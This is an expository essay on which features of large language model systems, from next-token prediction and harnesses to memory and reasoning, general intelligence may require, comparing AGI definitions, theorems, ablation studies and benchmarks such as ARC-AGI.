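# Which features of large language model systems general intelligence may require

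## The parts of a language-model system and how to test whether one is required

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Companies build chat assistants, coding agents and research tools around such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly as wide a range of abilities as a person, though researchers dispute the definition and which features of today's language models an AGI would have to share. The candidates include next-token prediction, learning from examples in the prompt, written reasoning, tools, long-term memory, control software and an internal model of the physical world. Some people argue that language models already have a feature AGI requires, while others argue that the models lack a required feature and that the present line of work will stall without it.

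Both kinds of claim are ambiguous, because "required" has several meanings and people often use a product name such as ChatGPT or Claude for a system with many parts. It helps to know those parts first.

### One request, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a programmer's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

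Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working folder and, last, the programmer's sentence. The software then splits this text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an integer that marks its place in a fixed vocabulary.

The integers go into a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information across positions in the text. For each position, the network scores the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then processes each position separately.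 One run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next, a process called autoregressive generation. Because the number of layers is fixed, each forward pass has a fixed serial depth, which is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another.

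In the README case, the model first outputs a tool call, which is a request in a set format to run a command that prints the file. The model cannot run commands itself, so the surrounding program runs the command, adds the printed text to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. By then, the file on the programmer's disk contains the change the programmer wanted.

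Engineers call the surrounding program a scaffold or, increasingly, a harness. Some writers use "scaffold" for whatever the software assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the program that runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two overlap in practice, because the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents as the work goes on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), divides the harness into six components: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and state, and a layer of checks and permissions.

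Each call Codex makes to its model is stateless, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation every time, and the continuity a user experiences comes from that resent text. The text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents the original. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes another method, a memory tool that lets a Claude model write notes to files that a later session can read.

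The network's weights stay fixed during all of this. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and they are set earlier, mostly in pretraining. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous corpus and computes a loss at each position of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss (the cross-entropy). The result is a base model, which is good at continuing nearly any kind of text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

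Developers then train the same weights further, usually first on examples of instructions and good responses and then by reward. In reward training, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and the training raises the probability of answers that scored well. The scores may come from a second network that imitates human preferences or, for code and mathematics, from a program that checks the result. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the common picture of this stage as a detachable filter over a neutral core, because this training changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. "Just a next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes the form of the output and pretraining, but it omits the later training and the rest of the system. Lin's example of such a system is GeneGPT, which connects a language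 model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Functions and implementations

Lin also distinguishes three places where such a system can keep information. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data. The context window holds the current conversation and any documents the scaffold has added. Files, logs and databases outside the model hold material that the scaffold can copy back into the prompt. All three are implementations of the same function, keeping information.

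The implementations have different weaknesses, so engineers mix them. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Isabella He, 2026) describes "context rot", the finding that a model recalls material from its context window less accurately as the window fills, well before it reaches the hard limit. In response, a designer may summarise the conversation, delete old tool results or move notes into files. The agent keeps information throughout, but the way it does so changes.

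A claim that some feature is necessary should specify which level it is about. Hardly anyone would deny that a general intelligence must keep information for longer than a moment. To say that it must have a context window is much bolder, because the speaker then has to rule out every other way of keeping information, including ways that nobody has invented. The confusion runs in the other direction too. A critic who observes that the weights stay fixed during use has established that one implementation of lasting memory is missing, and still has to argue that files and databases cannot do the job. (They may well not do all of it. A note can record a fact more easily than a skill.)

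Anthropic's engineers make the same distinction for commercial reasons. *Scaling Managed Agents* divides an agent into a log of events, a harness and a workspace for running code, and fixes only the interfaces between them. A tool is anything that takes a name and an input and returns a string, so the harness works the same way whether the tool is a server, a phone or a game emulator. The engineers expect Claude to keep needing ways to store state and run computations, but they don't commit to particular ones.

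### Three senses of "required"

A feature may be required by definition. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to "acquire and deploy competencies across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information. By that definition, a system that cannot learn new skills does not qualify, and no experiment could change that. A different definition would require different features. Bakshi counts a property as required only if a system without it would fall short of the definition across some non-trivial class of domains. The rule is this strict because humans are the only general intelligence available for study, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about people for a fact about intelligence.

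A feature is required by computation if someone can prove, from stated assumptions, that no system without it can solve a certain class of problems. Proofs about serial depth are the main examples. The assumptions are part of the result, but people tend to leave them out when they repeat it.

Other features are required in practice, meaning that no known method succeeds without them using feasible resources, though no proof rules one out. Large-scale text prediction is a good candidate. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) observes that the supervised training after this stage works only on a sufficiently large base model that has already learned to predict language. This is a strong pattern in how people have built these systems so far, but a new method could change it.

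In practice, requirements sometimes don't last long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness periodically clear the window and start a new session from a handoff note. These resets were essential for that model, but the next one they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer finished early and didn't need them.

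Arguments go wrong when they switch between senses of "required". For example, "Today's agents cannot finish long jobs without notes files" is a claim about practice. It does not support "Intelligence requires external memory", which sounds like a claim about computation, or perhaps about the definition of intelligence.

A reader can check a definitional claim by reading the definition. For other claims, a reader can look for a theorem, an experiment that removes the feature from a working system, or a capable system that never had the feature, though all of these can mislead.

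### When there is a theorem

Only a theorem can establish that all systems, including those nobody has built, require a given feature. But a theorem applies only to the problem it formally defines, which may differ from the one described in the headline.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, announced a proof that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They treat building such a system as a learning problem. The builder gets samples that pair situations with human behaviours and must find a program of limited length whose responses pass as human noticeably more often than chance. They argue that anyone who could do this efficiently could also efficiently distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than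 a coin toss, a task complexity theorists already consider intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the flaw is in the proof's assumption about where the samples come from. The proof requires a learner to succeed on every distribution a computer can efficiently generate, including some designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is a single, highly structured distribution. The proof works unchanged if "human cognition" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet" (a standard photograph collection), yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, but it does not establish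 that human-level AI is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not say it does.

Other theorems concern the right kind of system but assume an unlimited range of inputs. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can decide whether a path connects two points in graphs of every size. This problem, called graph connectivity, matters because many-step reasoning has the same structure. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can solve it if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*. Going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles log *n*. So even though the impossibility result holds, a transformer with a fixed but sufficient number of layers could handle every case that fits in its context window. Whether a given model has enough layers for a given input length depends on constants that the impossibility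 theorem does not specify.

Theorems also describe an idealised network. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass with the behaviour of small transformers trained for the study and large pretrained models. No theory fitted all the results. Some assume that each attention head picks out exactly one position, which implies that a transformer cannot reliably tell whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. But trained transformers learn to do this, even for strings longer than those they were trained on.

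Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" verdict often rests on weights that a theorist worked out by hand, and training may never find them. But even a correct "hard" verdict can come with the wrong explanation. Several theories imply that transformers cannot compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and the trained transformers did fail at it. However, they failed to fit even their training examples, which points to an obstacle in training rather than the theorized limit on what a transformer can represent. Someone using those theories to identify the missing feature would therefore have looked in the wrong place. All seven theories also leave out written reasoning. Altabaa and colleagues mention in a footnote that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can simulate any computation, given enough steps.

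### When someone takes the feature out

Removing a part and seeing what breaks seems to be the most direct test of whether the part is required. However, any damage may mean only that this particular network had come to rely on the part, because training adapts every part of a network to the others.

Layer normalisation is an example of a part that can seem indispensable if it is removed too abruptly. This step, present in nearly all large language models, rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models. Deleting every normalisation step at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced the steps one at a time with a fixed scaling and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The largest version, with 1.5 billion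 weights, ended up with a cross-entropy loss only about 0.03 higher than the original's on its main validation text. More training did not close that gap, so normalisation does contribute something, but the result shows that it is close to optional in a finished model.

The effect of removing a part can also depend on when it is removed. Transformers usually have positional embeddings, which mark each token's position in the sequence. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares three models. One was trained with positional embeddings for 16,000 steps. Another was trained without them for just as long and did worse throughout. The third was trained with them for 14,000 steps and without them for the last 2,000, and it matched the first. Positional embeddings evidently help a great deal in training a language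 model, but a trained model can run without them after a short period of adjustment, so a part may be required for building a model but not for using it.

Scaffolds raise a similar problem even though nobody trains them. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness in which one Claude agent planned an application, another wrote it and a third tested it. When the engineer tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time was more informative. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the harness no longer had to divide the work into short sprints, but the planner still improved the results. The tester was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the coding agent could do alone, and the new model had raised that limit. The result of removing a part therefore depends on the model, the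 difficulty of the task and the date of the test.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If an agent both summarises its conversation and keeps notes in files, removing either one may do little harm because the other takes over. Concluding that the agent can do without memory would be a mistake.

### When a system never had it

A single genuine counterexample can refute a claim of necessity. Consider the claim that every generally intelligent system must have in-context learning, the ability to improve at a task from examples or instructions in the context window without any change to the weights. Someone might offer Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, as a counterexample. Showing it a few sample games before a match does not improve its play, yet it is far stronger at chess than any human, with a rating of 3652 in April 2026 according to *How Reasoning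 Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

Stockfish does not refute the claim that general intelligence requires in-context learning. A counterexample would have to be generally intelligent and lack in-context learning, and Stockfish lacks in-context learning but plays only chess. It does refute the narrower claim that superhuman chess requires in-context learning. If someone argued that general intelligence requires in-context learning because looking many moves ahead requires it, Stockfish would show that the reason is false. The conclusion would then lack support, but it could still be true.

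Chess also shows how a test can miss a system's dependence on search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million weights, trained to judge moves directly from the board with no explicit search through future positions. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. So grandmaster play does not require search during play. But the transformer learned from about 15 billion move evaluations that Stockfish 16 had produced by searching, using the equivalent of some 8,864 days of computing time. The transformer was also weaker than the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, with a rating of 2299 against 2711 in a tournament among engines.

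Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is a second case. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level in a single forward pass. But the network was trained on games it played against itself using search. Neither engine shows whether a player could reach that level without search at any stage. Testing that would require a player with no search in its own training or its teacher's. The same doubt applies to diffusion language models converted from autoregressive ones, and to the claim that language models show intelligence can do without bodily experience, since they learned largely from text by people who had such experience.

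## Deciding what counts as general intelligence

Two groups of researchers have published lists of the abilities a general intelligence must have, and both lists include long-term memory. A coding agent that keeps nothing between sessions except a folder of its own notes would probably score zero for this ability under one group's testing rules. The other group's rules count the folder as part of the system, so the agent might do quite well.

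### Two checklists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of statistics on which human test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and each domain divides into narrower abilities with their own pass marks. To test induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, the tester gives the model Raven's matrices, which are patterns with a missing piece to identify, once in words and once as pictures. On each version, the model gets nothing for a result below the human median, one percentage point for a result between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two for anything higher.

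| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

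The zero scores for memory storage are largely due to the test conditions. A tester might teach the model an invented cipher, or introduce it to several fictional people, and ask about them after 48 hours' worth of other experience. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools switched off. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window has no record of what it was taught. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that engineers work around this with long context windows and document search, but call such methods "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They suggest adding a module whose weights keep adjusting with experience.

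In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a different list of ten abilities. They test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and require it to remember things but don't specify how. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then counts as more intelligent whenever someone writes a better harness for it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. A test of historical knowledge also stops measuring memory if the system can search the internet. They partly address these problems by giving the human comparison group the same tools.

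The lists differ in other ways. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) as separate faculties, and they count control of a body or robot as a way of producing output. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. They make speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately. These are decisions about what to call general intelligence. A claim that AGI requires long-term memory may therefore be true by definition on both lists without settling whether a folder of notes would meet that requirement.

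### What one missing ability does to the total

A single AGI score also needs a rule for combining the domain scores. If a system scores 60% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, its arithmetic mean is (9 × 60 + 0) / 10, or 54%, six points lower than if it had scored 60% in all ten. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one score is zero. Using the geometric mean therefore in effect makes every domain strictly necessary.

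Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for a total failure elsewhere, although human reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the limit as *p* approaches 0 is the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* give weak domains more influence on the result. Fourati averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above the total in the table) to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

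The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size, which depends on how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces zeros with a constant of 10⁻⁶ to keep them from breaking the formulas, which is why GPT-5 gets a geometric mean of 16% despite its zero for memory storage. In the example above, with scores written as fractions of 1, the same replacement would raise the geometric mean from 0 to about 16%, while a constant of 10⁻⁹ would give about 8% for the same system. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. This is weak support because the two scales have no common unit.

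In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects instead that a checklist omits whatever holds the abilities together. Philosophers of science call a kind a "homeostatic property cluster" if its members share many properties because certain mechanisms keep those properties together. A biological species is one example, and its mechanisms include reproduction and common ancestry. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is also such a cluster. On this view, evaluators should give more weight to abilities that others depend on, and should check that abilities survive delays and changed conditions.

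Reynolds asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can really be generally intelligent, but the sample weights in this proposal reduce memory storage from the original 10% to 7% and give reasoning 14%. Applied to the scores in the table, they would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%. The weights also rely on correlations among human test scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights partly because those correlations may not hold for machines.

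Reynolds's criticism about retesting is the stronger half. Reynolds proposes separate measures of whether a system's pattern of strengths holds up when conditions change, whether the system retains what someone has taught it, and whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts. A one-off test can miss all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They say that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

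### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, manage without a list of abilities. In their framework an agent receives observations and numerical rewards from an environment and sends back actions. Its value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, which they cap at 1. Its intelligence is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer program could describe:

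Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an ability counts through the reward it helps an agent get. In one of their toy environments, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. An agent that keeps a table of statistics on what followed each observation, but ignores its own earlier actions, misses this pattern. Extending the table one step further back solves the problem. Another environment contains a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward now, while climbing gives nothing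 now and a much larger reward on the next step, so an agent has to look two rewards ahead to choose well. Memory and planning both raise the score, but the definition puts no limits on the agent's internal workings, so a transformer, a table or a person pressing buttons would all be eligible. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, ranks below the simple table-based agent because it can do nothing outside chess.

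This generality makes the score impossible to calculate. No program can compute K for every environment, so the value of Υ is unknown for GPT-5 and for every human. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a practical test, and they wonder whether humans would score very highly.

The weights are also disputed. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argues that the formula ranks agents only relative to one probability distribution over problems. Someone who doubts that any distribution is objectively correct has little reason to call the result universal. The choice of programming language adds to the problem. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but because K is in an exponent, a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a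 million.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea of a single absolute scale of intelligence. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map, for example, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that anyone measuring intelligence has to state which range of tasks the measure covers.

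Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy nearly any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills, allowing for how far the test departs from the training. The last part has a formula:

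Generalisation difficulty = H(*S* | *T*) / H(*S*)

*S* is the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and *T* is the shortest one that performs perfectly in training. H(*S*) is the length of *S*, and H(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* given *T*. The difficulty is zero if the training solution works on the test, and it approaches one when the training solution is almost no help.

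On a strict reading, a language model with fixed weights does badly by this definition. Chollet's example of an intelligent system is a training procedure for neural networks, and the frozen network it produces is only a "skill program". But the formal definition requires only an internal state that changes in response to feedback, and a context window that fills up with the results of earlier moves seems to qualify. So the definition requires learning but doesn't specify where in the system it must happen. The basic version also doesn't require memory that lasts from one task to the next, since the state starts each task blank, though Chollet says the framework extends to lifelong learning.

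The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced in the same work, applies these ideas. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that infants are thought to have, such as that objects persist and that small numbers of things can be counted. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24.03%, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That entry built on a method that briefly trains the model further on each puzzle's examples.

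ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.43%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

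The harness accounts for the difference. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra can run at six levels of reasoning effort. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across those levels with the standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with OpenAI's method. On this test, keeping Astra's earlier reasoning mattered far more than having it reason more at each step.

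The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust OpenAI's announcement of an AGI era. The strength of that reason depends on whether the model or the whole system is being judged. Burnell and colleagues' approach is to test the whole system, which would support using the higher figure, since OpenAI designed the context management to go with the model. ARC Prize reports both figures but believes an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra still falls short of that standard.

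Using OpenAI's method at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. But the action count covers only experience inside the game. Under Chollet's definition, prior knowledge and earlier experience also count against a system, and Astra had an enormous amount of both from its training. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

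### Competence shown in behaviour

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI had already arrived. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and propose to judge machines as people judge one another, by what they say and the problems they solve. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four hold that language models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

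Much of their case consists of rejecting proposed requirements. They say a general intelligence can make errors and work differently from a brain. It does not need a body, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Nor does it have to learn efficiently, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This last point contradicts Chollet, who holds that we cannot judge the two players' intelligence from their equal skill without comparing what each needed to acquire it.

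Chen and colleagues also drop agency as a requirement. They accept that language models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could answer questions accurately without ever asking one. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader who disclaims any expertise, thought this dismissed agency too quickly. Conner suggests it is plausible that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If that is correct, Chen and colleagues are merely assuming that the requirement is false when they point to an oracle.

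Conner is right that the oracle example doesn't settle the matter, but the requirement combines finding goals in a new situation with choosing one's own projects, and a system could do the first without the second. Astra had to work out the goal of each ARC-AGI-3 game for itself, which is at least a limited form of finding goals, but it didn't decide to play. Whether a general intelligence must also choose its own projects is again a matter of definition.

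Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with humans but dismiss the demand for motor control as biased towards humans. If moving about counts as a cognitive task, their definition seems to include it, and if it doesn't, they need a reason for leaving it out. They can reply that "almost all" tasks allows exceptions, but then whether a system counts as AGI depends on which exceptions one allows.

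The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further and denies that behaviour could ever be enough. An imaginary look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is conceptual: intelligence depends on the internal process as well as the output, so a behavioural definition leaves out something essential. Two other replies make the same objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that Chen and colleagues mistake success at tasks for intelligence and have changed what AGI has historically meant. The look-up table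 refutes the claim that the right outputs guarantee intelligence. It is less useful for judging an actual language model, which is far too small to store its answers that way and must be computing them.

### Real work as a test

If the standard is doing almost all human cognitive tasks, paid work is an obvious place to look for tasks that AI systems can't do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had commissioned and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That figure may be a poor guide to newer agents, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen.

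A low score on this index is evidence against the claim that AI can replace professionals across the board. It is weaker evidence against the view of Chen and colleagues, who compare machines with individual people, because few individuals could complete a wide mix of freelance jobs to a professional's standard either. Hendrycks and colleagues would also object to using the index to decide what counts as AGI, since their definition concerns cognitive abilities and deliberately excludes economic value.

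### What each definition settles in advance

In the table below, "included" means that a system without the feature does not fully meet the definition. "Left to evidence" means that the definition does not address the feature, so showing that it is necessary requires a theorem or an experiment. "Not required" means that the definition's proponents explicitly leave the feature out, or that their framework supplies it from outside the system.

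| Candidate feature | Checklist of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Efficiency at learning skills (Chollet) | Reward across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Human-level behaviour (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |
| Learning within a task | Included | Included | Left to evidence | Left to evidence; efficiency not required |
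| Memory that lasts between sessions | Included, with external tools off | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |
| Written reasoning | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |
| Tools and control programs | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |
| World model | Partly included, through tests of physical plausibility and navigation | Basic knowledge of objects and space assumed | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |
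| Sight and hearing | Included | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |
| Control of a body | Not required | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Not required |
| Choosing its own goals | Left to evidence | Not required; the task sets the goal | Not required; reward sets the goal | Not required |

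## Training by next-token prediction

None of the four definitions includes next-token prediction, so the claim that general intelligence requires it needs other support. People more often claim that predicting text well enough would be sufficient for general intelligence. Neither claim implies the other, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for both.

### Why predicting text might produce general ability

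A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying its probabilities for the individual tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and, with the sign reversed, gives the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, added up over the text:

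Loss = −Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that the chain rule of probability holds for every distribution over sequences. So for any way of producing text, including planning backwards from the last line, some next-token predictor would produce the same text with the same probabilities. The rule doesn't guarantee that training will find that predictor.

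The loss also measures compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The sum over all tokens is the size of the compressed text, not counting the model, which the decoder also needs. A lower loss therefore means a smaller file, and Lin accordingly calls language models "generative compressors".

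The argument that next-token prediction can lead to general ability starts from its link to compression. Compression works by exploiting regularities, and the regularities in a text come from whatever produced it. If the corpus contains millions of sums, memorising them takes a lot of room and doesn't help with a new one such as "48,215 + 17,906 =", whereas a model that can add will predict them all. Similarly, knowing the rules of chess helps predict the record of a game, and knowing what each person wants helps predict what they say in a quarrel. People write about nearly everything they do, so a good enough predictor of all their writing would have to model most of what they do.

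Training a network to predict one token at a time evidently doesn't limit it to representing one token at a time. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) surveys studies that found activation patterns inside language models corresponding to particular people and places, whose names often span several tokens.

The argument is strongest for a near-perfect predictor, and real models are much less accurate than that. The loss is an average over tokens, most of which are routine, so a model can predict nearly all of a proof correctly but miss the one step that matters, with little increase in its loss. A model can also learn a simpler way to predict the text than modelling what produced it.

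Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that next-token prediction is sufficient for general intelligence. If anything, the chain rule is a reason to doubt that it is necessary, because the rule works in any order. A model could predict the last token first, or start in the middle, and the product of the conditional probabilities would still be the probability of the whole text.

### Teacher forcing and the star graph

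During training, the model gets the correct earlier tokens at every position, whatever it would have written itself, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue from its own output, and Yann LeCun argues that errors then build up over a long text. He assumes that training produced a good next-token predictor, but Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which training fails to produce one.

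The task is to find a path through a graph in which several separate arms lead out from one central node. Take a graph with two arms:

7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 5 → 8 → 2

The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start (7) and the goal (2). The correct answer is 7, 5, 8, 2. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 8 leads to 2, only 5 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 5.

Under teacher forcing, though, the model can fit most of the answer without working backwards. To predict the 8, it already has "7, 5" in its input, so it only has to look up the link that starts at 5. To predict the 2, it looks up the link that starts at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

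The shortcut fails only for the first step, because two links start at 7. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to use the backward method, so it would have to learn the whole method from the first step alone. If the method consists of four operations and the network could try ten candidates for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and getting three of the four operations right improves the prediction no more than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions that formalise this picture, that learning time grows exponentially with the number of operations.

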